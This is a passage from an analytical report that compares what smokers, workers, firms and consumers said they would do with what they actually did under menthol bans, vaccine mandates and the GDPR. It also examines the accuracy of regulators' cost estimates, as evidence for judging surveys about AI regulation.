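Those who did find menthols most often bought them on First Nations reserves, land that the Canadian government holds for the use of Indigenous communities. The ban applies there too, so these purchases were illegal. But this finding is based on only 13 people who had last bought a menthol brand, 6 of whom bought it on a reserve.

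Chung-Hall and colleagues conclude that the bans did not increase illegal purchases. The share of all smokers in the survey who bought cigarettes on reserves was 9.7% before the bans and 9.2% after. Their test for menthols alone covers only nine smokers who bought them both before and after the bans, four of whom used reserves each time. That is too few people to detect anything but a huge change. An earlier study found that smokers bought more cigarettes on reserves in provinces with a ban than in provinces without one. Chung-Hall and colleagues object that it counted all cigarettes together, though menthols made up only about 5% of the Canadian market. This is a reasonable objection, but it doesn't explain why purchases of all cigarettes rose.

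Sales records don't depend on smokers' memory or honesty. *Analysis of Wholesale Cigarette Sales in Canada After Menthol Cigarette Bans* found that legal menthol sales fell to zero in all ten provinces and that the bans reduced total legal sales by 4.6%. If a fifth of menthol smokers quit and a tenth bought illegally, legal sales would fall by about 1.6%, because menthols had a small share of the market. The larger fall could mean that some smokers cut down without quitting, or that more of them bought illegally than reported it in the interviews. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0% to 8.2%, so the sales figures are also compatible with the survey.

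The Ontario smokers' stated intentions (11.2%) forecast evasion fairly well. A month after the ban, 14.1% had used contraband, and 10.5% of the national cohort were still smoking a real menthol brand in 2018. Firms would probably be less candid because they have more to lose by admitting such plans.

The amount of evasion also depends on the wording of the ban. In the Netherlands, 33% of menthol smokers still smoked menthols about a year after the ban, 40% had switched and 26% had quit. *Smoking prevalence and purchasing of menthol cigarettes since the menthol flavour ban*, a study of Great Britain, suggests a reason the results differed from Canada's. Canada prohibited menthol as an ingredient, while the EU prohibited it only as a "characterising flavour", which still allows cigarettes that contain some menthol.

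### Bans that smokers could drive around

Some US states and cities have banned menthol cigarettes, but smokers can often buy them a short drive away. Tam, Jimenez-Mendoza and colleagues (2023), in *Responses to Real-World and Hypothetical Menthol Flavor Bans Among US Young Adults*, surveyed 734 menthol smokers aged 18 to 34 in 2021. Those who had been unable to buy menthols as usual reported what they did, and the rest predicted what they would do under a national ban.

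| | Did after a real local ban | Would do after a national ban |
|---|---|---|
| **People who smoked but didn't vape** | | |
| Quit all tobacco | 3.6% | 29.6% |
| Use e-cigarettes | 3.9% | 14.7% |
| Keep smoking | 95.3% | 72.2% |
| **People who smoked and vaped** | | |
| Quit all tobacco | 9.0% | 12.4% |
| Use e-cigarettes | 43.7% | 41.4% |
| Keep smoking | 86.9% | 71.8% |

(Respondents could choose more than one answer.)

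Among people who only smoked, eight times as many predicted they would quit as actually quit. In Ontario, more smokers tried to quit than had predicted they would. The American smokers may have overestimated their willpower, but the two groups in the survey also faced different rules. Eight in ten of those who had experienced a real ban bought menthols in another state, town or country, and a national ban would remove most of those options. The groups were also different people, and many of the real bans began around the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted shopping and smoking habits.

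People who already vaped predicted their e-cigarette use almost exactly, probably because many of them expected to carry on as before, like the firms in the American business survey on AI.

Even people who expect to evade a ban may be wrong about how they will do it. Of those who expected to keep smoking menthols under a national ban, 54.2% said they would try to buy them online, but only 7.7% of those under actual local bans had done so. Local bans give smokers less reason to buy online, which partly explains the gap.

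Results from other American surveys about a hypothetical national ban vary so much that a forecaster could defend widely different estimates by choosing among them. In the 16 publications that Wright and colleagues reviewed, the share of menthol smokers who intended to quit ranged from 7.0% to 65.7%, with a median of 29.0%. Part of this variation comes from how researchers defined quitting. The 7.0%, for example, refers to giving up all tobacco, a much bigger step than giving up menthols.

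Asking the same people before and after a ban avoids some of these problems, but it is hard to do on a large scale. *A Longitudinal Study of Perceptions of the Massachusetts Menthol Ban* followed 14 smokers. Before the ban, five planned to stop buying menthols, two planned to buy fewer, and three weren't sure what they would do. Six months after the ban, four had stopped and six were buying fewer. In a sample this small, each person accounts for about seven percentage points.

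Smokers also can't plan for products that don't exist yet. After California restricted flavoured tobacco in December 2022, menthol sales fell by 90% within a year, according to a study led by RTI International, a research institute. Over the same period, sales of cigarettes labelled "non-menthol" rose by 708%. Manufacturers had designed some of these to imitate menthol's cooling sensation with synthetic additives. A smoker who told an interviewer in 2021 that they would switch to non-menthols might have ended up smoking one of these, which would comply with the law but not do what lawmakers intended.

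### Workers who said they would leave

The vaccine case is the closer parallel to a firm's threat to leave a country, because people said they would leave their jobs rather than accept a rule. In *Half of Unvaccinated Workers Say They'd Rather Quit Than Get a Shot*, Barry, Christiano and Neimand (2021) asked 1,036 Americans in June 2021 what they would do if their employer required vaccination. Among employed respondents, 16% said they would quit, start looking for another job, or both, as did 48% of those who described themselves as hesitant about the vaccine. In a poll by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health policy organisation, 50% said they would quit.

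Some of the 16% probably had nothing to fear from a mandate. Almost a quarter of the sample were hesitant. If the same was true of employed respondents, hesitant workers account for roughly 11 or 12 of the 16 percentage points, and workers who weren't hesitant account for the other four or five. Some of the workers who weren't hesitant may have objected to compulsion on principle, but anyone already vaccinated could have met the requirement by showing a vaccination card.

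Houston Methodist Hospital gave its roughly 25,000 workers until 7 June 2021 to get vaccinated. About 15% were unvaccinated before the mandate. The hospital fired 153 people or accepted their resignations, exempted 285 for medical or religious reasons, and let 332 defer. By late July, only 2% of staff were unvaccinated.

| | People | Share of all staff | Share of those unvaccinated before the mandate |
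|---|---|---|---|
| Fired or resigned | 153 | 0.6% | 4% |
| Exempt | 285 | 1.1% | 8% |
| Deferred | 332 | 1.3% | 9% |
| Got vaccinated | about 2,980 | 12% | 79% |

The right-hand column is based on 15% of 25,000, or 3,750 people. The bottom row is an estimate of how many of them remain after subtracting the other three groups, assuming that everyone in those groups was among the 3,750.

### Choosing the denominator

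The 153 departures were 0.6% of all staff, or 4% of the staff whom the mandate required to act. The survey's 16% is a share of all workers, so it should be compared with the 0.6%, and it was about 26 times too high. The survey's 48% is a share of hesitant workers, so its nearest match is the 4%, and it was about 12 times too high. Comparing the 48% with the 0.6% would mix the two groups and make workers' exaggeration look nearly eighty-fold.

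Barry and colleagues come close to this mistake. Their headline refers to half of unvaccinated workers, but they calculate the resignation rate at another employer, Indiana University Health, by dividing 125 resignations by all 35,800 employees, which gives 0.3%. Most of those employees may already have been vaccinated and so have had no reason to leave over the mandate.

The choice matters just as much for a survey of firms. Suppose 5% of firms sell an AI system that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties short of prohibition. If 30% of those firms say they would withdraw it, the survey predicts that 1.5% of all firms will withdraw a product. Both figures are accurate, so a trade association could truthfully publish the 30% and a ministry the 1.5%. To estimate how many high-risk systems customers would lose, a forecaster would need the 30% and the size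 of each firm.

Even with matching denominators, the survey greatly overpredicted departures. If Houston's unvaccinated staff resembled the hesitant workers in the survey, about 1,800 (48% of 3,750) would have said that they would quit or look for another job. At most 153 left, so the follow-through rate was no higher than 8.5%, compared with about half for voluntary health behaviour. Barry and colleagues suggest that this is because quitting means losing a salary, whereas telling a pollster you will quit has no such consequence. Some workers could also have meant their answer as a protest or a threat. In June 2021 many employers had not yet decided whether to require vaccination, so a worker who opposed it had a reason to sound determined.

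### Why the true gap is smaller than twelvefold

The survey combined quitting with looking for another job, a much weaker commitment, so its figure can't show how many people meant they would resign immediately. A nurse who accepted the vaccine in June, started applying elsewhere in July and left in November would have done what they told the pollster, but wouldn't be among the 153.

Barry and colleagues also report no figure for workers who would seek an exemption. At Houston Methodist, four times as many people got an exemption or a deferral as left. Some had medical reasons and would never have resigned, but others may have wanted to avoid the vaccine while keeping their jobs. Together, the 770 people who left, got an exemption or deferred were 20.5% of those unvaccinated before the mandate. If all of them are counted, the survey's 48% was a little over twice too high. The fairest multiple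 is between that and twelve, but we can't tell where without knowing why each person applied for an exemption or deferral.

The two groups also differed. The survey covered all kinds of jobs across the whole country, while Houston Methodist employs hospital workers, who may have faced compulsory flu vaccination before. Barry and colleagues note that few people quit over those earlier mandates. "Hesitant" and "unvaccinated" are also different categories, since some unvaccinated staff in Houston may just not have got round to vaccination. Those staff would readily comply, which lowers the share who leave.

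Other employers on Barry and colleagues' list also lost few people. A New Jersey care provider lost five of its 527 workers, a retirement community in Illinois two of 250, and a nursing home in rural Alabama six of 260. The Alabama home lost 2.3% of its staff, almost four times the rate in Houston, but Alabama's vaccination rates were among the lowest in the country. If half the home's staff were unvaccinated before the mandate, the six who left were 4.6% of them, about the same share as in Houston. Delta Air Lines, also on the list, charged unvaccinated workers an extra $200 a month for health insurance instead of requiring the vaccine, and fewer than 2% of its employees quit over the policy.

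These employers are unlikely to be typical. All of them imposed mandates by September 2021, when employers could often still choose whether to do so, and those that expected a mass walkout had good reason not to. The survey asked everyone, including staff at the employers that held back. A law that required every employer to impose a mandate would reach those workplaces too, and staff losses there could be larger.

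Resignations can also do serious local damage even when the average rate is low. Barry and colleagues mention a hospital in Lowville, New York, that had to close its maternity ward after dozens of staff left rather than get vaccinated. That many resignations would barely change a national figure, or even the rate among Houston Methodist's 25,000 workers.

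## The GDPR: what firms and consumers said and what they did

Before the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, pollsters asked executives the same kind of question put to smokers and hospital workers, but the executives had to answer for whole companies, not just themselves. The European Union adopted this privacy law in April 2016 and applied it from 25 May 2018, so firms had two years to prepare.

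The GDPR covers almost any use of information about people in the EU, even by foreign firms that sell to them. People can ask a firm to show them, correct or delete the data it holds about them. Firms need a legal basis for using the data, such as the person's consent, and must report leaks to the regulator within 72 hours. Each country's data protection authority enforces the law and can fine a firm up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

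### Would firms be ready on time?

According to Capgemini's *Championing Data Protection and Privacy Report* (2019), 78% of firms had expected to be ready for the GDPR when it took effect, but only 28% had complied more than a year later. Capgemini concluded that companies had "vastly overestimated" their readiness.

The 78% comes from a survey that Capgemini ran in March and April 2018. A week before the law took effect, Capgemini used the same survey in *85% of firms struggle to comply with GDPR by deadline* (2018) to warn that 85% of firms would not be ready. British firms were the most advanced in the survey, and only 55% of them expected to be "largely or completely" compliant on time, so the average across countries could not have reached 78%. If the 78% is right, it must describe a looser kind of readiness or a later date.

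A later date is plausible. In 2018 Capgemini also reported that one in four firms would not be fully compliant by the end of that year, so about 75% would be. This figure is a better comparison for the 28% than the 78% is, because it also concerns full compliance. If the samples were comparable, the follow-through rate was at most 37% (28 divided by 75). But Capgemini did not question the same firms twice. In 2018 it interviewed 1,000 executives in eight countries, all from organisations with revenue above $1 billion. In 2019 it interviewed 1,100 in ten countries, adding Norway and India.

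The survey did somewhat better at ranking countries. The 2018 forecasts put Britain, Spain and Germany well ahead of Sweden. A year later, Britain and Germany were at 33% each and Sweden was at 18%. Spain, second in the forecasts, was at 21%. With perhaps 125 executives per country, though, a gap of a few points could be chance.

Capgemini sells the technology and advice that firms use to comply, so it gains when executives fear they are behind. Bitkom, the trade association of Germany's digital industry, also has an interest in the law, but it has collected data more consistently. Since 2016 it has surveyed a representative sample of German firms with 20 or more employees by telephone, and its *Ten Years of GDPR* (2026) reports the results.

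| Survey | What the figure counts | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Capgemini, spring 2018 | Would be ready on time | 15% |
| Capgemini, spring 2018, Germany only | Would be largely or completely compliant on time | 51% |
| Capgemini, spring 2018 | Would be fully compliant by the end of 2018 | about 75% |
| Bitkom, early 2018 | Had fully or largely implemented the law | 7% |
| Bitkom, end of 2018 | Had fully or largely implemented the law | 63% |
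| Bitkom, 2019 | Had fully or largely implemented the law | 67% |
| Capgemini, 2019, Germany only | Had achieved compliance | 33% |

Much of the disagreement comes from whether firms that are only "largely" compliant are counted as compliant. In 2019, about twice as many German firms were compliant by Bitkom's standard as by Capgemini's. German executives look over-confident only by the strict standard. By the looser one, they forecast their position fairly well, since 51% expected to be largely compliant in May 2018 and 63% said they were by the end of the year.

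Bitkom's series also shows how late firms did the work. The share of firms that had largely implemented the law was zero in 2016 and 2017, then rose by 56 percentage points during 2018. A forecaster who judged the response from progress a few months before the deadline would have been far too pessimistic.

The share then fell to 57% in 2020. Bitkom attributes the drop to a ruling that year by the EU's top court, which struck down the main arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, so firms had to reassess contracts they had thought were finished. A firm that promised in 2018 to comply was therefore aiming at a standard that later changed. By 2024 the share had recovered to 71%.

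### What outsiders could check

All these figures are firms' reports about themselves, and firms seem to report the easy steps more confidently than the hard ones. PwC Luxembourg's *GDPR and Data Privacy Survey of the Luxembourg Market* (2020) drew 111 responses. ITnation reported that 83% of respondents had decided how long to keep personal data, but only 12% said their IT systems properly enforced the limits. In a 2019 Ponemon Institute survey published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, 85% had appointed a data protection officer, but only 18% were highly confident that they could notify the regulator of a data breach within 72 hours.

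Cookie banners, the notices that ask website visitors to accept tracking, are one of the few parts of GDPR compliance that anyone can inspect. A site that tracks people has to make refusing as easy as accepting. For *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) replayed archived copies of 11,364 websites from 30 European countries and checked the banners for a "reject all" button. The compliance rate they measured was 2.94% in 2018 and 30.66% in 2024. Their software missed about a third of the banners that lacked the button, so the true rates may be lower.

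The German firms may still have answered Bitkom honestly. Dimova and colleagues studied websites across Europe, and a firm with a bad banner could sincerely call itself largely compliant because the banner is only one of its many duties. But the banner costs websites more than any other duty. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, cites research in which the price of an online advert doubled when the advertiser could identify the user across sites. Regulators also fined nobody in the online advertising business until the end of 2020.

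Dimova and colleagues found higher compliance rates in countries whose authorities issued more guidance and penalties. After the French authority fined Google in December 2021 for making cookies hard to refuse, Google changed its banners across the EU. If firms follow through on promises to comply mainly when they expect a penalty, researchers surveying them about a future rule should tell them how strictly the government will enforce it.

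### How much trouble did firms expect?

In 2016, 25% of the firms in Bitkom's survey expected the GDPR to make their business processes more complex. In 2025, 81% said it had. The firms underestimated the GDPR's effect, whereas the workers who threatened to resign over vaccine mandates overstated their reaction and mostly stayed.

Firms' forecasts were more accurate closer to the date the law took effect. In early 2018, 51% expected more complexity, and 63% reported it in the quarter when the law took effect, an error of 12 percentage points. The error was 38 points for the 2016 forecast, when no firm had made much progress. Like the Korean start-ups that had not read the AI law, most firms in 2016 were probably guessing.

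The share reporting more complexity rose another 18 points in the seven years after the law took effect. Some of that increase comes from court rulings and later EU legislation that no respondent in 2016 could have foreseen. Bitkom also had to change its question from what the law "will" do to what it does, and it counts everyone who agrees even somewhat. The 81% therefore shows how many firms noticed extra complexity, but not how much.

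Firms' incentive to complain also changed. When Bitkom first surveyed them, the EU had already adopted the law, so they had little to gain from a pessimistic answer. By 2025 they were calling for reform, and 72% agreed that Germany was "going overboard" with data protection. The 2025 answers may therefore be more strategic than the earlier forecasts they are used to check.

Firms may have forecast the GDPR's benefits accurately, although Capgemini's results look like another case of low expectations. In 2018, 28% of firms expected the law to bring them a competitive advantage. In 2019, 92% of compliant firms said they had gained one, but only 28% of firms were compliant. If the other firms gained nothing, about 26% of all firms had an advantage, close to the 28% that had expected one. Compliant firms may also have been better run to begin with, which could explain part of their advantage.

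Expectations about lost revenue are harder to test. Digiday's *Companies monitor revenues and user opt-ins post-GDPR* describes a survey of 22 companies at a London event in May 2018. About half expected the law to reduce their revenue, and nearly three-quarters of those expected to lose less than 25%. Johnson cites one study of websites worldwide, which estimated that page views and online sales to EU users fell by at least 0.5%, and another in which a large publisher lost a modest amount of advertising income. Both results fit the forecast, but few outcomes would have contradicted a range as wide as 1% to 24%.

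### Did firms leave Europe?

Around the end of 2016, the accountancy firm PwC surveyed 200 senior executives at American companies with more than 500 employees. Some companies were considering moving operations out of Europe altogether, according to National Law Review's *As the GDPR Compliance Date Looms, Risks and Budgets Grow in Tandem* (2017). Jay Cline, PwC's head of US privacy, expected more of them to reconsider the return on their European investments.

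The firms' concrete plans suggested that most would stay. Information Age's *What are US companies' view on GDPR?* reports that 77% planned to spend at least $1 million on preparing for the law. The most common way to reduce legal exposure, which 64% mentioned, was to centralise their data centres in Europe. An analyst who assumed that every company reconsidering Europe was likely to leave would have been wrong about some that were about to invest more there.

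Some companies did leave Europe. Digiday's *Ad tech firms are quitting Europe, blaming the GDPR* names two American advertising technology firms, Drawbridge and Verve, that announced they would close their European operations shortly before the deadline. Verve, which had 15 people in London and Munich, said the infrastructure it would need under the GDPR cost too much. An anonymous industry executive suspected that such firms were using the law as a scapegoat, since small American vendors had long struggled to win European clients and blaming regulators sounded better to shareholders.

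This makes threats to leave hard to test, because even a company that leaves may give the wrong reason. The departures also don't show what share of the firms that said they might leave did so. Nobody matched the firms that closed with the firms that had told a pollster they might, and the departure of two advertising companies is weak evidence about the large multinationals that PwC surveyed.

Firms with few European customers lost the least by withdrawing. The Los Angeles Times and the Chicago Tribune, which blocked European readers, got about 85% and 90% of their desktop traffic from North America. The potential fines gave such firms another reason to leave. A company with worldwide revenue of €1 billion, of which €10 million came from Europe, would risk a fine of up to €40 million to keep €10 million in sales. If half its revenue came from Europe, it would risk the same fine to keep €500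 million. By 2025, 63% of German firms told Bitkom that data protection encourages AI developers to relocate outside the EU, but that is an opinion about other firms.

### The apps that disappeared

The largest claim about exit under the GDPR comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which uses quarterly data on the availability of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had normally disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect. About a third of all apps vanished around that time, but they accounted for only about 3% of usage, as one would expect if developers abandoned apps that earned too little to be worth updating.

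Janßen and colleagues could not find a group of apps unaffected by the GDPR. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared. In six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Either the GDPR affected developers outside the EU about as much as those inside it, or something else was causing apps to disappear.

*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* (Kollnig and Binns, 2022) proposed an alternative explanation. Google had announced that it would remove outdated apps and was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. More than 100,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March, weeks before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the number of apps in its store stayed flat between the first two quarters of 2018.

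Janßen and colleagues had judged that Google's policy changes came too early or too late to explain the spike. They pointed out that apps that asked for sensitive information were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as other apps (29.7% against 15.6%), and that the apps that left had received few updates. But a purge of outdated apps and privacy violators would produce the same two patterns. Without Google's records of which apps it removed, neither side can determine how many developers chose to leave.

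The best evidence that the law caused some exits comes from the same researchers' October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey could not reach developers who had given up entirely, so it may understate the effect. Still, one in seven developers removing an app is much less than a third of all apps exiting.

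The evidence on new apps is stronger. Janßen and colleagues estimated that the number entering Google's store fell by 47% after the law took effect. Entry into Apple's store also roughly halved by late 2018, which Google's purge can't explain. Total usage of new apps, relative to the number of Android users, fell by 45%, so the missing apps would probably have included popular ones as well as failures. From this, the researchers calculated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps. That estimate assumes that the GDPR caused the whole fall in entry, and there is still no unaffected group of apps to check this against.

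A study in Johnson's review avoids the problem by comparing industries within the UK. In industries that the British regulator examined more closely, 12% fewer firms entered the market and 13% more left it, relative to the others. These effects are much smaller than those in the app stores.

### What consumers said they would do

Capgemini's 2018 survey also covered 6,000 adults in seven European countries. Of these, 57% said they would take action against a firm if they knew it was failing to protect their personal data. Within that group, 71%, or about 40% of all the adults surveyed, said they would stop doing business with the firm.

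The closest comparison is with people who had learned that a company had lost their data. Citi (2017) reproduces figures from RAND, an American research organisation, on what customers did after their most recent notification of a breach. 11% had stopped dealing with the company, 23% gave it less business, and 65% said the breach made no difference. People were therefore nearly four times as likely to say they would leave as to have left. If spending less also counts, the ratio falls to between 1.2 and 1.7, because 34% had left or spent less and between 40% and 57% had said they would.

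These were different people, and they answered before the GDPR applied. Customers may also forgive a company that was hacked more readily than one that was careless, and Capgemini asked about careless companies.

Since 2018, consumers have also been able to complain to a data protection authority. Thomson Reuters (2019) cites the European Commission's count of 95,180 complaints by January 2019, roughly one for every 5,400 people in the EU. The most common subjects were telemarketing, promotional emails and video surveillance, which annoy people directly, whereas they cannot see that a database is badly secured.

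In 2019, 50% of the American firms that Capgemini surveyed and 46% of the French ones had received more than 1,000 queries about personal data. Answering 1,000 queries is a lot of work for a legal department, but at a firm with a million customers, they would come from at most 0.1% of customers. Johnson warns economists not to assume that people use their new rights enough to matter economically.

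Of the company executives Capgemini surveyed, 71% had said that consumers would take no significant action, and executives seem to have predicted consumers' behaviour better than consumers did. Executives had seen how customers reacted to earlier scandals, while consumers were imagining a situation they had rarely thought about. When a rule's effects depend on public reaction, it may be worth asking the people who deal with the public as well as the public itself.

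Websites influenced whether users consented to tracking. Half of the companies at Digiday's event expected at least half of their users to agree to share data. Other companies, surveyed by PageFair, a firm that studied ad blocking, expected just 3% of users to allow anyone to track them across the web. In the studies Johnson reviews, only a small group of users refused tracking, which seems to support the higher forecast. However, visitors who clicked "accept" may have done so only because refusing took longer. In 2018, fewer than 3% of the banners that Dimova and colleagues examined met their test for easy refusal.

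Consumers did visit websites less often, a change that Capgemini had not asked about. Across 6,387 websites, weekly visits were 4.88% lower three months after the GDPR took effect and 10.02% lower after 18 months, according to *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024). The smallest sites and those that people visit for pleasure lost the most, while nearly a quarter of all sites gained visitors. Estimates across studies range from almost no change to a fall of 15%. Johnson points out that the companies supplying such data may be unable to count visitors who refuse tracking, so some of the missing visits may still have happened.

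### What firms did with their data

Firms correctly predicted the direction in which their use of data would change. In May 2018, Becker's Hospital Review reported an IBM survey of more than 1,500 business leaders in which 80% of companies planned to reduce the personal data they collected. In an earlier survey covered by Computer Weekly, 28.5% of organisations said they would consider cutting their investment in cloud computing (storage and processing power rented over the internet), and 24% said they had already begun to.

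*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) measured how firms responded to the GDPR, using a large cloud provider's records on tens of thousands of firms from 2015 to 2021. It compared firms that operated only in the EU with similar firms that operated only in the US. Changes that affected both groups, such as a general move to the cloud, cancel out, leaving an estimate of the law's effect. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power than they would have if they had kept pace with the US firms.

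The surveys could not have produced the 26% figure, because they counted firms rather than amounts of data. Total storage would fall by about 26% if 80% of firms each cut theirs by about a third, which would be a mild adjustment across the economy, or if 30% of firms each cut theirs by nearly 90%, which would be a near-shutdown of data storage at those firms. To tell these cases apart, a pollster has to ask each firm how much it would cut.

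Demirer and colleagues then estimated that the GDPR made firms cut back on data as if its cost had risen by 22% on average, with increases ranging from 15% in manufacturing to 28% in software. But data makes up only 23% of what firms spend on storing and processing information, so the cost of producing information rose by 3.9%. Information is a small part of most firms' costs, so total production costs rose by 0.08% in manufacturing, 0.16% in services and 0.62% in software.

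Across all the EU firms in those industries, that comes to €18.1 billion a year. These percentages are far smaller than Bitkom's 2025 survey might suggest, since 97% of firms in it called the effort of data protection high. Both findings can be accurate. Demirer and colleagues estimated only costs that rise with a firm's output, which would leave out a one-off legal bill, and they excluded multinationals. A manager who spends every Friday on data protection paperwork may also rate the effort as high even if it adds little to the firm's costs.

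### Effects that no one was asked about

None of the surveys described above asked how the law would affect competition, although researchers have documented that effect in several markets. Websites buy services such as advertising and visitor statistics from outside suppliers. According to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), some 27,000 leading websites cut their use of such suppliers by 15%. They tended to keep the big suppliers and drop the small ones, so the market became more concentrated. Johnson reports that the number of suppliers per site recovered within months. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) concludes that the overall structure of online tracking is largely unchanged and that the law may have left fewer, larger companies in control of it.

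A pollster would have struggled to detect the rise in market concentration, because no website owner intended it. Each owner decided only which suppliers to drop. But a survey that asked owners to name those suppliers could have shown that many planned to drop the same small companies.

The surveys also left out investors. Johnson cites a finding that the number of venture capital deals in EU technology firms fell by 26% relative to the United States after the law took effect. Foreign investors pulled back more than local ones. If some of them moved their money to American start-ups, the comparison would overstate the fall, because the American total would have risen.

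Surveys of firms are even more likely to miss apps that are never launched. A survey can ask existing developers whether they plan to withdraw, but in 2017 there was no way to identify the people who would have started a company in 2019. This lost entry may have harmed consumers in the app market more than the exits did, since the apps that disappeared had few users.

The law also changed the behaviour of firms with little business in Europe. Websites with few European visitors cut the number of suppliers they used for those visitors by more than websites with a mostly European audience did. Johnson attributes this to the fine, which depends on worldwide revenue even when a firm earns almost nothing from Europeans.

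### The savings from a single law

Before the GDPR, each EU country had its own version of an older privacy law. When the European Commission proposed a single law in 2012, it expected firms that served several countries to save money by following one set of rules. German firms shared some of this optimism early in 2018, when 70% of those in Bitkom's survey agreed that the GDPR would create fairer competition within the EU. By 2024 only 48% agreed, and 84% said that data protection required more effort than when the law took effect.

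Agreement about fair competition is an imperfect measure of administrative savings, because a firm might spend less on lawyers in 27 countries and still resent a rival whose regulator is more lenient. But the savings depended on regulators applying the law in the same way, which they have not done. By September 2022, Spain had issued 496 fines and Germany 115. Several of the studies Johnson reviews found that the law had larger effects in countries where firms considered their regulator strict, and Dimova and colleagues still found national differences in cookie banners in 2024.

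The Commission's design included a "one-stop shop", which lets a company deal mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its European headquarters. For Google and Meta, that country is Ireland. The French authority fined both companies anyway, under France's own privacy laws.

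## Predicted and realised costs of regulation

Pollsters mostly asked firms whether the GDPR would be a burden. Officials writing impact assessments must also estimate a rule's cost in money. Environmental and workplace-safety agencies have published such estimates for decades, and researchers have compared some of them with what firms spent. These estimates are also forecasts of behaviour, because a rule's cost depends on which firms comply and how.

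### How agencies estimate compliance costs

To predict the cost of a proposed standard, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually picks one or more technologies that would meet it, estimates what a plant would pay to install and run them, and multiplies by the number of plants that would need them. That number depends on the baseline, meaning what firms would do without the rule, so it excludes plants that would have installed the technology anyway.

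Many US pollution laws encourage this method by requiring the EPA to base its standards on technology that is already available. Firms can meet the standard however they like, so they will use the EPA's technology only if nothing else is cheaper. The EPA's cost estimate is therefore closer to the most that firms would pay than to the most likely amount.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson report in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999) that most of the data used for such estimates come directly or indirectly from the regulated industry. For its rules on pulp and paper mills, the EPA asked the main trade association for help, since it could collect figures from its members or pass on the agency's questionnaire. The EPA also hires contractors, who bring in industry experts, often former employees of the industry.

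Firms sometimes supply cost estimates that are too high even when they aren't trying to influence regulators. An analyst has little reason to spend weeks finding the cheapest way to meet a rule that may never pass, and may just quote the price of standard equipment.

Other answers are strategic, and whether firms understate or overstate their costs depends on the kind of rule. Harrington and colleagues cite a 1977 argument that firms gain by understating their costs when the government plans a pollution charge, presumably because low costs suggest that a small charge would be enough. If the government plans to issue a limited number of tradable permits, firms gain by overstating their costs, since high costs are a reason to issue more permits.

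Arros and Brownlee (2015), in *Overestimating the Costs of Compliance with Environmental Regulation*, describe a study of what oil companies said about the EPA's Renewable Fuel Standard, which requires the use of biofuels. The companies stressed the economic danger when addressing regulators but told shareholders that regulation was an ordinary cost of business. Ethanol producers, who stood to gain, told both audiences much the same thing. An official who doubts a firm's consultation response could therefore compare it with the firm's annual report.

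### Checking 25 rules

Harrington and colleagues found 25 rules that had both an official cost forecast (an ex ante estimate) and a fairly detailed measurement made afterwards (an ex post study). Ten came from the EPA, eight from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, four from California and three from other countries. They left out industry's own forecasts. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within the agency's stated range of error or within 25% of its estimate.

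| Number of rules | Forecast too high | About right | Forecast too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit of pollution reduced | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Quantity of pollution reduced | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The paper's abstract says that agencies underestimated total cost for six rules, but six is the number of rules for which they underestimated cost per unit. They underestimated total cost for only two rules, both small.

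Cost per unit and quantity need separate checks because errors in the two can cancel out in the total. Suppose an agency expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each on equipment, for a total of $20 million. If 200 plants turn out to need the equipment and it costs each of them $100,000, the total is still $20 million, even though the agency predicted twice the actual cost per plant and half the actual number of plants.

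Across the 25 rules, errors in total cost and in cost per unit often differed in direction. Agencies overestimated the total cost of 12 rules. Among those 12, they overestimated the cost per unit for seven, got it about right for two, and underestimated it for three.

OSHA's 1970s standard for coke ovens, one of those three, cost industry far less than OSHA had forecast, mainly because compliance was incomplete, although each unit of improvement cost more than expected. OSHA's limit on workers' exposure to lead was also cheap partly because it achieved less than planned. Employers mostly relied on hygiene and protective gear instead of the engineering changes that OSHA had costed, and exposure was still above the legal limit in 1994.

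Harrington and colleagues mark four of the 12 as rules where compliance differed substantially from what the agency had assumed. Without those four, agencies still overestimated total cost for eight rules and underestimated it for two. The EPA and OSHA together overestimated cost per unit six times and underestimated it six times. The tendency to overestimate cost per unit came from the Californian and foreign rules, where agencies did so in six cases out of seven.

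### Where the errors came from

All the baseline errors in the sample made forecasts too high. OSHA overestimated how many workers its cotton dust rule would affect and how much asbestos workers were exposed to before its 1972 rule. The EPA's forecast for its acid rain programme left out about two million tons of sulphur dioxide cuts that would have happened anyway, partly because railway deregulation made it easier to bring in low-sulphur coal.

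Unforeseen innovation also lowered costs. OSHA's 1974 limit on vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic, cost manufacturers 20–25% of what the agency had predicted. Within a year of the rule, a new process for stripping the gas out of the plastic was on sale. Sometimes people only need to change their habits. Officials expected a limit on hexachlorobenzene, a toxic chemical, to force American farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but farmers took precautions and had to destroy only three.

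Some industry warnings about cost are hard to judge afterwards because innovation takes time. If a government delays a rule because of a high estimate, firms may use the extra years to find a cheaper method. The original estimate then looks too high, although it may have been about right for the rule as first proposed.

Two more causes of overestimates come from how agencies write rules. Officials often soften a rule shortly before publishing it, and Harrington and colleagues suspect that they don't always recalculate the cost. Firms also complain to agencies when an estimate is far too low, but hardly anyone has a reason to complain when it is far too high.

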